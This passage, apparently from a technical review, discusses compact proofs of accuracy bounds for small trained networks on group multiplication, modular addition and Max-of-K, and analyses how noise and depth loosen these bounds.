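*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) argues that networks trained on this task converge to the same solution across architectures, seeds and training settings, and that the clock and pizza algorithms are two views of it. If so, a proof strategy like Yip and colleagues' might cover many of these networks. But the bound in that proof depends on irregular phases, which differ from one trained network to the next even when the algorithm is the same.

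The method is also limited by the labour it takes. Yip and colleagues describe it as highly labour-intensive and say that it needs automated tools to be practical. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which continues the work on compact proofs, identifies the key bottleneck as the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task. It proposes a single procedure that would turn any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that breaks down the activity of several layers into a large set of features, few of them active at once. The nonlinear neurons are again the difficulty, because an error arises wherever several features feed the same neuron. The paper estimates that error by replacing $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with the cruder bound $|x|$, so it doesn't use anything like the integral that made the modular-addition layer tractable.

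## Group multiplication: a proof that works for some trained networks and fails for others

Yip and colleagues bounded the error of half a nonlinear layer. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi, Gross and a colleague proved accuracy bounds for whole networks with such a layer. They trained 100 networks to multiply elements of a group, a structure explained below, and tried to prove a bound for each one. The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 under the more cautious title *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

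These networks have two inputs, one layer of ReLU neurons and an output. Unlike transformers, they have no attention and no sequence of tokens. They belong in the comparison because their certificate, like the others, describes an idealised network and bounds how far the real one can differ from it. Two research teams had also already published different explanations of the same networks, so one can turn these explanations into proofs and compare the bounds. Gross's slides for the Topos Institute list the groups project as "ground truth for comparing mech interp approaches".

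### Permutations of five objects

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, list three conditions the rule must meet: the grouping of a longer product doesn't matter, combining with one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers modulo 59 form a group under addition, so the task in the previous section is a special case of group multiplication.

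The main example is $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The product $xy$ means doing $y$ first and then $x$. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If $y$ swaps objects 2 and 3 and $x$ swaps objects 1 and 2, then $xy$ sends 1 to 2, but $yx$ sends 1 to 3.

An input is a pair $(x, y)$, and the network has to name the product. There are $120^2 = 14{,}400$ pairs. Each network has 128 neurons and computes

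$$\text{logit}_z(x,y) = \beta_z + \sum_{i=1}^{128} U_{z,i}\,\text{ReLU}\big(l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big),$$

where $l_i(x)$ and $r_i(y)$ are what the two inputs add to neuron $i$, $U_{z,i}$ is the weight of that neuron in the logit for answer $z$, and $\beta_z$ is a constant offset. Wu and colleagues trained all 100 networks on the same 5,760 randomly drawn pairs, starting from different random weights. Their average accuracy on all pairs is 100% to the precision reported.

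### What each neuron computes

Five points on a sphere in four dimensions can all be equally far apart, like the four corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each permutation of the five points is a rotation or reflection, which can be written as a $4 \times 4$ matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the product of the two permutations. A map from a group to matrices that preserves multiplication in this way is called a representation. It is irreducible if it can't be split into representations of lower dimension.

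Wu and colleagues found that the neurons come in families. In a family that uses the five corners, each neuron belongs to a pair of corners $j$ and $k$, and all neurons share one direction in the four-dimensional space. Let $h_1, \dots, h_5$ be the heights of the corners along that direction. Up to scaling, neuron $(j,k)$ outputs

$$\text{ReLU}\big(h_{x^{-1}(j)} - h_{y(k)}\big),$$

where $y(k)$ is the object to which $y$ sends $k$, and $x^{-1}(j)$ is the object that $x$ sends to $j$. The two heights are equal if the product $xy$ sends $k$ to $j$, because then $y(k)$ and $x^{-1}(j)$ are the same object. A neuron that fires is therefore evidence that $xy$ does not send $k$ to $j$, and its output weights lower the logits of all answers that do.

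Adding up the 25 neurons, and leaving out a term that is the same for every answer, gives

$$\text{logit}_z(x,y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{5}\text{ReLU}\big(h_{x^{-1}(z(k))} - h_{y(k)}\big).$$

For the right answer, every term is zero, so its logit is zero. In the example above, suppose the heights are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The wrong answer "leave everything in place" gets a term of $h_1 - h_3 = 2$ from object 2 and zero from the others, so its logit is −2. As long as the five heights differ, every wrong answer has a negative logit, and the right answer leads by the smallest gap between two heights.

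The lead doesn't depend on $x$ or $y$. Changing the inputs only changes which neuron computes which part of the sum, so the logit for $z$ depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z = xy$. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. It resembles the step in modular addition where choosing a different answer reshuffles the neurons around the circle, and Gross told Filan that the earlier symmetry inspired this one. The networks' design doesn't enforce bi-equivariance, and the trained networks have it only approximately.

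Other families use other irreducible representations, each with its own set of vectors that the group permutes. A family needs one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in its set. $S_5$ has two similar four-dimensional representations, but the smallest set has 5 vectors for the first and 10 for the second, so a family needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. This explains why trained networks learn the first much more often, which had puzzled earlier researchers.

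### Two earlier explanations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, observed that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation. They proposed that the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices and multiplies them. To score each possible answer, it would multiply this product by the inverse of the answer's matrix and sum the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is largest when the result is the identity. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved the observation about single neurons for networks that separate right from wrong answers as widely as possible, if the neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's proposal does not explain how ReLU neurons would multiply the matrices.

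Stander and colleagues described the same networks in terms of cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. In the family above, the 24 permutations that send $k$ to $j$ form one coset. On their account, each neuron rules out one coset of wrong answers, and together the neurons leave only the right one. The account doesn't specify how strongly a neuron fires when it should, and it omits the offsets $\beta_z$.

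Wu and colleagues prove that a table of weights satisfies both earlier descriptions exactly when it has the form they propose, so both earlier accounts were right about single tables. They add an account of how a neuron's three tables are related and how the neurons fit together. The neurons share a direction, and every pair of vectors is present with equal strength.

### The certificate

The certificate program takes the weights and a list of labels that gives each neuron a representation, a pair of vectors and a direction. It checks that the labels are consistent and builds the idealised network they describe. This network is bi-equivariant, so running it on one input gives the margin $M$ by which the right answer leads on all 14,400 pairs.

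The program then has to show that the real network is close enough to the ideal one. Let $n(x,y)$ be the list of the 128 neuron outputs for a pair, and mark everything belonging to the ideal network with a tilde. For every answer $z$, the two networks' logits differ by at most

$$\|U-\tilde U\|\cdot\|n(x,y)\| \;+\; \|\tilde U\|\cdot\|n(x,y)-\tilde n(x,y)\| \;+\; \max_{z'}|\beta_{z'}-\tilde\beta_{z'}|.$$

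Here $\|n\|$ is the length of the list as a vector, and $\|U\|$ is the length of the longest row of $U$. The limit holds because the sum of the products of two vectors' entries is never larger than the product of the vectors' lengths. Like the max row-diff bound, the limit ignores signs. The program has enough compute to calculate the error on the right answer's logit exactly, and it adds this error to the limit. If the total is less than $M$, the network is certain to be right on that pair. The accuracy bound is the share of pairs that pass this test.

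The program still visits every input and computes the neuron outputs, but it saves work by not computing all 120 logits. For 128 neurons and a group of 120 elements, the number of operations falls from the order of $128 \times 120^3$, about 221 million, to $128 \times 120^2$, about 1.8 million. The average running time fell much less, from 2.01 to 0.61 seconds, or 30% of the brute-force time.

Gross told Filan that such a proof explains both how an idealised network gets the right answer and how this particular network does approximately the same. He described the second part as fiddly matrix multiplication without much insight, but said it took the same form in the work on Max-of-K, modular addition and groups.

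### Results, and the comparison with cosets

For 45 of the 100 networks, the proven accuracy is at least 95%. The average across all 100 is 51.0%, because roughly half of the bounds are close to 100% and most of the others are 0%. The linear baseline would prove about 30% for every network in the same running time, so the explanation proves much more than the baseline for nearly half of the networks and less for the many networks with a bound of zero.

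The form of the certificate partly explains this split. Every pair has the same lead $M$, so if the error bound varies little between pairs, nearly all pass or nearly all fail. The bounds on the direct path in Max-of-K were similarly all-or-nothing.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a certificate for the coset explanation with the same asymptotic complexity. It averages each neuron's weights over the cosets to get an idealised network, takes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves open, and applies the same limit on the distance. The bound was 0% for every network because, although the idealised networks put the right answer ahead, the limit on the distance was larger than the lead. Training networks without the offsets, which the coset explanation ignores, didn't help. They don't describe a certificate for the account of Chughtai and colleagues, which treats the ReLU as a black box.

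The comparison is informative because an ordinary test, intervening on the trained network, could not distinguish the explanations. Stander and colleagues had used such interventions to support theirs. For example, swapping the weights for the two inputs cut accuracy to 1%, and replacing the ReLU with an absolute value improved the error measure used in training. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks. Yet every intervention changed the results in the same direction as before. Swapping the weights reduced accuracy to 4%, and the absolute value again improved the error measure.

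A bound of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than a bound of 95% is for one. Turning an informal explanation into a certificate involves choices, and Wu and colleagues made those choices for cosets while proposing the rival explanation. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been unnecessarily harsh. A better certificate for cosets might prove a bound above 0%, although it would have to fill the gaps in the coset explanation.

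A proof of this kind could test a newer claim. According to the abstract of the Fields Institute talk *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, the seemingly conflicting descriptions all refer to one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem (a rule for recovering a number from its remainders).

### Why the bound failed for 55 networks

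Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds don't fit the explanation. In some, the neurons of a family don't share one direction. The reshuffling argument then fails, because moving a neuron to a different part of the sum also changes its direction. These networks tend to have larger weights and do worse on the training measure, which suggests that training got stuck in a poor solution. Even so, their directions all lie in a single plane, so there seems to be further unexplained structure. In other networks, some pairs of vectors have no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum the way the modular-addition networks approximate an integral.

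The explanation was wrong or incomplete for 38 of the 100 networks, so the bound failed for them. The average bound is 82.3% over the other 62 networks and 51.0% over all 100. Since $0.62 \times 82.3\%$ is 51.0%, the 38 networks contribute practically nothing to the overall average.

That leaves 17 networks that apparently fit the explanation but have bounds below 95%. The published averages imply that their mean bound is between 35% and 49%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the share of misfits as 45%, which would leave about ten such networks.) For these networks, the leftover weights are the more likely cause. When Wu and colleagues replaced the weights of the fitting networks with their idealised versions, the training measure improved in every case. So the idealised network almost certainly gets every pair right, and the real one does too, but the proven limit on the distance between them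 is too large to give a high bound. Some of the 17 may just have poor labels. The program that groups the neurons by their vectors is fragile, and Wu and colleagues ran it several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

The leftover weights weaken a bound on cross-entropy loss, the training objective, more than a bound on accuracy, because the loss also depends on how confident the network is. If the right answer's logit provably exceeds each of the other 119 by at least $m$, the loss on that pair is at most $\log(1 + 119e^{-m})$. A margin barely above zero proves that the network gets the pair right, but it only limits the loss to about 4.8, the same loss as giving all 120 answers equal logits. Neither of the two methods Wu and colleagues tried gave a meaningful bound on the loss.

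The explanation also fits fewer networks on other groups. For the 24 permutations of four objects, 48% of the trained networks were misfits. For the 60 permutations of five objects made with an even number of swaps, 78% were, even though Wu and colleagues doubled the number of neurons to give the networks room for every pair. They still got useful bounds for some networks on both groups. Missing pairs are more common when the smallest sets of vectors are large compared with the group, and these sets are relatively small for the group of all permutations of five objects. Some groups also have representations that need complex numbers, and for these Wu and colleagues have only a conjecture about the algorithm and no certificate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses the patterns that networks learn on finite groups in general, including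 those with complex representations, but a theorem about what training tends to produce would not bound the leftover weights of any one network.

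## How much of the lost accuracy is due to noise

Gross and colleagues name compounding structureless noise as a key challenge for compact proofs. The three tasks can be used to check how much accuracy is lost to noise, because the networks are small enough to compare each bound with the exact accuracy.

### Where the Max-of-K proofs lose accuracy

The Max-of-K networks get 99.92% of sequences right on average. The table breaks down the gap between this accuracy and the proven accuracy, in percentage points, for two proofs. Neither proof multiplies out the attention-score matrix or the direct-path matrix. One bounds the attention noise after multiplying three of the four matrices, and the other does no matrix multiplication for the attention scores.

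| Source of the loss | Partly multiplied-out attention bound | Linear-cost attention bound |
|---|---|---|
| Worst cases in the cubic proof | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Grouping inputs in the sub-cubic proof | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Noise in the attention scores and direct path | 9.2 | 41.9 |
| Total | 38.9 | 71.6 |
| Proven accuracy | 61.0% | 28.3% |

In the first proof, most of the loss comes before the program approximates any matrix. Grouping the smaller numbers lowers the bound from 0.953 to 0.702, and this step still uses the exact entries of every matrix. Noise accounts for about a quarter of the total loss. Bounding the attention noise lowers the bound by only 2.7 percentage points, and the direct path accounts for the rest of the loss from noise.

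In the second proof, noise causes 59% of the loss. Limiting the attention scores to linear time lowers the bound from 0.702 to 0.316, even if the program computes the direct path exactly. So noise is the largest source of loss only under the tightest limits on computation, and at this size those limits save no computation. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, noise is not the largest source even in linear time, where it accounts for 24 points and grouping for 32.

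The loss due to noise would look a little larger if one subtracted it first, because each increase in the required gap between the maximum and the smaller numbers lowers accuracy by about 6 points at first but by less than 3 by the time the gap is 17.

Much of the grouping loss probably comes from the copying matrix. To skip the loop over smaller numbers, the program has to replace their exact entries with extremes. This loosens the bound on the attention scores only slightly, because they follow a simple rule. The only known rule for the copying matrix is that its diagonal is large, so the program has to use the worst case in each group for every smaller number in it. A rule for those entries might tighten the bound as well as shorten the proof. The copying matrix also lengthens the proofs, which the table doesn't show.

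Part of the grouping loss could also be counted as noise. The positional terms and the direct path are small, and the program allows for the worst case of each at the same time. The mean+diff trick, which only changes how the program adds such worst cases, doubled the bound. The average bounds don't show how much of the remaining 25 points comes from such small terms, so the 9.2 points in the table are a minimum for the accuracy lost to noise in the first proof.

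### Modular addition and group multiplication

There is no accuracy bound for modular addition, so the share of lost accuracy due to noise can't be calculated. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of half the nonlinear layer, and their bound is 11 to 16 times the error they measured. Much of this gap comes from the irregular placement of the neurons.

This irregularity is a problem because of the nonlinearity. For the linear half of the ReLU, a program can compute the table of effects with about 1.8 million multiplications, after which the arrangement of the 512 neurons no longer matters. No similar method works for the absolute-value half. Yip and colleagues attribute the loose bound to a gap in their own understanding: "we don't completely understand numerical integration".

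In group multiplication, noise causes a minority of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss comes from networks that the explanation doesn't fit. This is true of both sets of published figures, which differ between versions of the paper. The version titled *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, by Wu and colleagues, reports an average bound of 50.4% over all 100 networks and 91.7% over the 55 that fit. The other 45 networks therefore add practically nothing to the average and account for 45 of the 49.6 missing points. That leaves fewer than 5 points for leftover weights and poor labels in the networks that do fit. In the other set of figures, 38 networks don't fit and account for 38 points, which leaves 11 for the networks that do.

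| Task | Network | Cheapest non-vacuous proof | Bound | What blocked a shorter or tighter one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | One-layer transformer with attention only | Sub-cubic, with linear-cost noise bounds: $\mathcal{O}(v^2k^2 + v^2d)$ | 28.3% accuracy on average (true value 99.9%) | The program has to multiply out the copying matrix, and the noise bounds ignore signs |
| Addition modulo 59 | One-layer transformer with constant attention and 512 ReLU neurons | One pass over the neurons: $\mathcal{O}(d_{\text{mlp}} + p)$ | Relative error of half the layer at most 0.48 to 0.70 (measured 0.03 to 0.05); no accuracy bound | Nobody knows a cheap way to compute how far the neurons' errors cancel |
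| Product of two permutations of five objects | 128 ReLU neurons, no attention | Idealised network plus a distance bound, in about a third of the brute-force time | At least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, 0% for most others | The explanation doesn't fit 38 to 45 of the networks, and the program computes the neuron outputs for every pair |

### Are nonlinear steps the harder problem?

Gross told Filan that the nonlinearities seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. In the same conversation, he said that the biggest problems still to solve are those that deal with randomness. These statements are compatible. In a linear part of a network, a proof can always multiply the matrices, so noise reduces the proven accuracy only if the proof avoids that multiplication. In a nonlinear part, this option isn't available, and the proof has to bound the noise whether or not there is a good way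 to do it.

The three tasks only partly support the remark about nonlinearities, because each allowed an exact argument for the nonlinear step. The argument used convexity in Max-of-K and a reshuffling of the neurons in the other two. The bounds were loose because the real network differed from the idealised one. For a network trained on a less symmetric task, there may be no such exact argument, and the nonlinear step would then be an obstacle even without noise.

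### Missing understanding, or no short explanation

Gross and colleagues give two explanations for loose bounds. One, in an appendix, is that loose bounds are a sign of gaps in our understanding of the network, which better interpretability should close. They add that the difficulty of proving things about larger networks is really the difficulty of understanding them. Gross made a stronger claim to Filan, that finding reasonably sized proofs is in some sense "understanding-complete".

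The group networks are the best evidence for this view. All 100 have the properties that the two earlier explanations describe, so they would all have passed a check for those properties. Wu and colleagues discovered that they did not understand about half of the networks when they tried to prove bounds and failed. But even according to the appendix, a shorter description will usually lose something, however good it is.

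The other account, a speculation in the main text, is that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up. Gross gave Filan the example of random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other. Verifying this for a particular set requires taking the dot product of each pair, and he said that doing it faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

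The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. Someone who knows that the vectors are random knows why they are nearly perpendicular, and has nothing more to discover. A proof can't use that reason, because only almost all sets of random vectors are nearly perpendicular, and this set might be an exception. If knowing that the vectors are random counts as a complete explanation, we can have one and still prove only a loose bound.

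### Computing with many small errors

Gross and colleagues cite *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) for the view that no short explanation exists. In superposition, a network represents more features (here, yes-or-no facts about the input) than it has dimensions. Each feature gets a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, so reading one feature picks up a little interference from the rest. Hänni and colleagues asked whether a network can compute with features stored this way, assuming only a few are on at a time.

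Their basic task is to report, for every pair among $m$ features, whether both are on. The obvious layer uses one neuron per pair, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. They prove that a layer of random weights almost always works with far fewer neurons. The readout for a pair adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of the others. If only one feature is on, the two groups have the same average output and the result is about zero. If both are on, their weights add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second. With standard normal weights and nothing else on, the average outputs are about 0.80 and 0.33, and rescaling turns the difference into 1. The remaining error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ neurons.

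Nobody designed this layer, and its weights have no pattern. It works because many random deviations average out, which is the case Gross and colleagues consider.

The theorem covers only one layer, however. Errors may grow exponentially when such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues construct a separate error-correction layer. It takes up to about $d^{1.5}$ features with a little interference and returns them with less. Alternating the two kinds of layer gives networks whose depth can be any polynomial in $m$. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also attributes an earlier construction's one-layer limit to accumulating error, and its own construction is designed to remove that error. Neither result shows that errors stay small through the layers of a random deep network.

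So the citation supports the speculation less than it seems to. Where errors don't build up with depth, these constructions explain why, and a proof might be able to use that explanation. If every correction layer provably shrinks errors, the proof doesn't need to follow them through the whole network. But it would still have to show that a particular trained layer shrinks errors for all combinations of features, which again requires a long check of random-looking weights. The Max-of-K networks also differ because they have only one layer, and their errors build up across four matrices multiplied together inside it.

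It is unclear how much of this happens in trained networks. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on the language model GPT-2 small as weak evidence of error correction, because slightly changing the internal activations hardly changed the output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions similar, newer evidence from large language models and describes a dispute about a toy network that must compute 100 features with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues argued that with the usual training, the network mostly exploits a shortcut in the task, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a different training loss does produce computation in superposition.

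### Evidence that would decide between them

The most direct test is to replace the unexplained weights with random ones. If the random weights behave like the originals and the bound is just as loose for them, the looseness can't come from a pattern in the weights that the proof missed. The attention noise in Max-of-K comes close to this result, since the little structure it has explains only a small part of the looseness. This part of the network therefore seems to have no short explanation.

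In modular addition, the leftover weights contained a pattern, the doubled second frequency, which Yip and colleagues found in about 84% of neurons across the 151 networks. If 116 neurons of equal weight had independent random phases, the integral's error would typically be about 0.26, or 31% of the integral's average size. The measured error at that frequency is 5%, so training has arranged the phases and weights much better than chance would. This suggests a rule that someone could find, although training may only have adjusted a few weighted sums and left no simple rule for individual neurons.

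Another test is whether bounds from proofs of a fixed length improve as people study a network for longer. The mean+diff trick was an improvement of this kind, because it relies on a fact about the network. Further improvements would be evidence that the lost accuracy is due to missing understanding rather than noise. A lack of progress would be weaker evidence for noise, since there may be a rule that nobody has thought of.

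Settling the matter for weights that pass the randomisation test would require a mathematical result showing that typical random matrices have no short certificate that their product is small. Gross told Filan that he had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up.

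## How proof length and tightness should scale

Gross and colleagues trained another 604 Max-of-K networks to see how the same proof strategies scale to larger problems. These networks take up to 20 numbers as input or use a vocabulary of 128 instead of 64. The table gives average accuracy bounds and rounds FLOPs to the nearest power of two. Its last column is for the sub-cubic proof that bounds the attention noise in linear time.

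| Input length | Vocabulary | Brute-force FLOPs | Cubic FLOPs | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic FLOPs | Sub-cubic bound | Linear-cost attention bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 64 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 0.941 | $2^{22}$ | 0.705 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 64 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 0.914 | $2^{23}$ | 0.674 | 0.392 |
| 20 | 64 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 0.884 | $2^{24}$ | 0.561 | 0.322 |
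| 10 | 128 | $2^{96}$ | $2^{31}$ | 0.882 | $2^{24}$ | 0.622 | 0.350 |

The true accuracy is between 99.5% and 99.9% in every row, though for inputs longer than four it is an estimate from samples.

### Longer inputs and a larger vocabulary

Brute force quickly becomes infeasible as the input gets longer. For 20 numbers, it would take about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and proves an accuracy of 88.4%. With the same computation, the linear baseline would prove an accuracy of about $10^{-36}$.

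The cubic proof's bound falls slowly as the problem grows. The gap between the bound and the true accuracy widens from 4.6 percentage points for sequences of four numbers to 11 for twenty, and doubling the vocabulary for sequences of ten lowers the bound from 0.914 to 0.882. The bound falls partly because the program counts a sequence as right only if every smaller number in it passes the test, and a longer sequence has more smaller numbers that might fail.

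Noise lowers the accuracy bound less on longer inputs. Bounding the attention noise in linear time lowers it by 39 points for inputs of four numbers and 24 points for inputs of twenty. Bounding the direct path without multiplying it out lowers it by 7 points for four numbers and 2 for twenty.

Noise probably matters less for longer sequences because of the attention scores. If a proof requires a gap of $g$ between the two largest numbers, it can cover about $((65-g)/64)^k$ of the sequences of length $k$. By this formula, the linear-cost bound corresponds to a required gap of 17 for four numbers but only 4 or 5 for twenty. The two largest of four random numbers are about 13 apart on average, and the two largest of twenty only about 3, so a network trained on longer sequences has to tell closer numbers apart. If its scores rise more steeply as a result, the same amount of noise corresponds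 to a smaller gap.

The quality of the interpretation also predicts the tightness of the bound less well on longer inputs. The ratio of the two largest singular values of the attention-score matrix explains 41% of the variation in tightness between networks for inputs of four numbers, but only 22% for inputs of twenty.

These experiments show how much accuracy the asymptotically shorter proofs lose, but not how much computation they save. For twenty numbers, as for four, the main sub-cubic variants all take about the same number of FLOPs. For twenty, that number is about $2^{24}$, because the $v^2k^2$ operations for the softmax outnumber the $v^2d$ for multiplying out a matrix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, $v^2d$ is $2.5 \times 10^{12}$, $vd^2$ is $5 \times 10^{10}$ and $vd$ is $5 \times 10^7$.

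None of the three studies varied depth. Each network has one layer of attention, one layer of neurons, or one of each. The slides from the Topos Institute list exponential growth with the number of layers among the open problems for scaling compact proofs. They suggest induction heads, which use two attention layers to continue a repeated pattern, as a toy model for studying this growth.

### Depth and width in products of random matrices

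Gross and colleagues did not calculate how quickly the bounds on noise should loosen with depth, but one can estimate this by treating the noise as random. Suppose $n$ matrices have independent, normally distributed entries with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $d$ be the inner width at which they are multiplied. Each entry of the product is a sum of $d^{n-1}$ terms, and each term is a product of $n$ entries, one from each matrix. The terms average zero and are uncorrelated, so the typical size of the sum is the square root of the number of terms, $d^{(n-1)/2}$.

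A linear-cost method such as the recursive max row-diff bound ignores the signs, so it adds up the sizes of the terms. The average size of a normally distributed number is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, which makes the average size of a term $(2/\pi)^{n/2}$. The bound therefore exceeds the typical entry by a factor of about

$$\frac{d^{\,n-1}\,(2/\pi)^{n/2}}{d^{\,(n-1)/2}} \;=\; \left(\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^{n/2} d^{\,(n-1)/2}.$$

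For the four leftover matrices in the attention scores, with $d = 32$, the formula gives a bound 73 times the true value. The measured bound of 97 is 52 times the true value of 1.85. The gap between 73 and 52 is about what one would expect, since the actual noise is 1.4 times as large as the average of its randomised versions, 1.31, and $97/1.31$ is 74. The close agreement between 73 and 74 is partly luck, because the measured figures are for differences within a row and the formula is for single entries.

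The formula also fits the methods that first multiply some of the matrices together and so ignore signs at only one point. For $n = 2$ it gives a bound 3.6 times the true value, and the two measured bounds of this kind are 3.1 and 4.3 times the true value.

A proof can also multiply together the largest singular values of the matrices. For a large square random matrix, the largest singular value is about $2\sqrt{d}$, so the bound for $n$ matrices is $2^n d^{n/2}$. Random matrix theory gives the true largest singular value of the product as

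$$d^{\,n/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{(n+1)^{n+1}}{n^n}} \;\approx\; d^{\,n/2}\,\sqrt{e\,\big(n+\tfrac12\big)}.$$

Apart from the common factor $d^{n/2}$, the bound doubles with each matrix while the true value grows like $\sqrt{n}$. For four matrices, the bound is 16 and the true value is 3.5, a ratio of 4.6. For the attention noise, the measured ratio is 43 to 10.7, or 4.0. The two outer matrices in that case are $64 \times 32$ instead of square, which lowers the predicted ratio to about 3.7.

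| Matrices multiplied | Ignoring signs, $d = 32$ | Ignoring signs, $d = 1{,}024$ | Product of largest singular values, any large width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 73 | 13,000 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 30,000 | 5.6 billion | 53 |

Each number in the table is the factor by which a bound exceeds the true value. If a method ignores signs, each additional matrix multiplies this factor by $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, which is 4.5 for a width of 32 and 26 for a width of 1,024. The loss from singular values doesn't depend on width, but finding them takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for a $d \times d$ matrix, compared with $d^2$ for reading its entries. The factors in the singular-value column are also relative to the true largest singular value, which for the attention noise gives a limit nearly six times the true difference within a row.

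Suppose the actual noise is a thousandth of the explained part's lead. A proof that ignores signs then works for a chain of five matrices of width 32, where the factor is about 330, but not for six. At width 1,024 it works for three matrices but not for four. If the noise were ten times smaller, the proof could handle one or two more matrices at width 32, but often no more at width 1,024.

Real networks differ from chains of random matrices. A proof can multiply out any stretch of a network that has no nonlinear step, so it may have to drop signs only about once per nonlinear layer. Transformers also add each layer's output to a running total instead of passing the signal through every matrix in turn. If a layer can turn an error of size $\delta$ into an additional error of at most $c\,\delta$, the worst case after $L$ layers is $(1+c)^L$ times the original error. For 32 layers this is about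 21 if $c$ is 0.1, and more than four billion if $c$ is 1. The growth is exponential either way, but the bound could still be useful if the provable value of $c$ were small. The calculation above suggests that methods using little compute will give values of $c$ far larger than the true ones, and that the gap will be larger in wider networks.

### The shape of the tradeoff

Proofs can be plotted with length on the horizontal axis and the accuracy bound on the vertical. The linear baseline is a straight line from zero to the true accuracy. Proofs that use an explanation should lie above this line, but it is less clear how the best bound changes as proofs get shorter. It might stay high down to some threshold length and then drop to zero, or it might fall smoothly, along a curve that rises as people understand the network better. Gross and colleagues sketch the smooth version, in which shorter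 proofs have lower bounds by default, and faithful understanding recovers much of the loss, though not all of it, with little extra length.

The Max-of-4 results rule out the straight line as an upper limit, because the cubic proof lies far above it. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, but its bound is another 25 points lower. At $2^{21}$ to $2^{22}$ FLOPs, proofs have bounds ranging from 70% down to nearly zero, so at a fixed length the bound depends heavily on how the proof uses what people know about the network. This supports the idea that understanding can raise the curve. The results do not show whether there is a threshold, because none of the main variants is much shorter than $2^{21}$ FLOPs.

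The earlier results do suggest what determines the shape. For a given budget, a proof can limit the total effect of noise to some amount $E$, and it counts an input as right if the explained part's lead on that input is larger than $E$. So

$$\text{accuracy bound} \;=\; \text{share of inputs whose lead exceeds } E(\text{budget}).$$

If the leads vary a lot between inputs, the bound falls gradually as $E$ grows. If they are all about equal, the bound drops from nearly 100% to zero over a narrow range of $E$. The attention noise in Max-of-K lowered the bound gradually, while the bound dropped sharply for the direct path and the group networks.

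Depth would probably make the tradeoff more like a threshold. If dropping the signs one more time multiplies $E$ by 26, most inputs will go from provable to unprovable in one step unless their leads are spread over a similarly wide range. Gross expects something similar for large language models. He told Filan that merging inputs the network treats almost identically, such as two capitalisations of the same word, could probably shorten a brute-force proof a little, but he imagined that most interpretations more complicated than this would "completely destroy the bound".

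Filan suggested judging interpretability by how much of the area between the baseline and the true accuracy its proofs capture. The result depends almost entirely on whether proof length is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, Max-of-4 looks nearly solved. The cubic proof sits almost at zero length, and running the network on the remaining 4.7% of sequences would then give the exact accuracy for about a twentieth of the brute-force computation. On a logarithmic axis, which the published plots use, much of the area at short proof lengths is still uncaptured. The linear axis is misleading for sequences of twenty numbers, where running the remaining sequences would take about $2^{145}$ FLOPs. Gross pointed out that the true accuracy is also the wrong comparison for very short proofs. A proof as long as one run of the network can hardly do better than checking one input,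 and nobody knows the best possible bound at each length.

Gross has a target for proof length alone. Brute force takes roughly the number of weights times the number of inputs, and he would like proofs that take the number of weights plus the number of inputs. This is sensible for a fixed dataset, where a proof has to look at every example. When the inputs are all possible sequences, a proof can do better by treating them in groups. For Max-of-4 the target is about $2^{24}$ FLOPs, and the sub-cubic proof takes only $2^{21}$. That is still about 250 times the number of weights, so shorter proofs may be possible, but they would have to deal with the noise in close to linear time.

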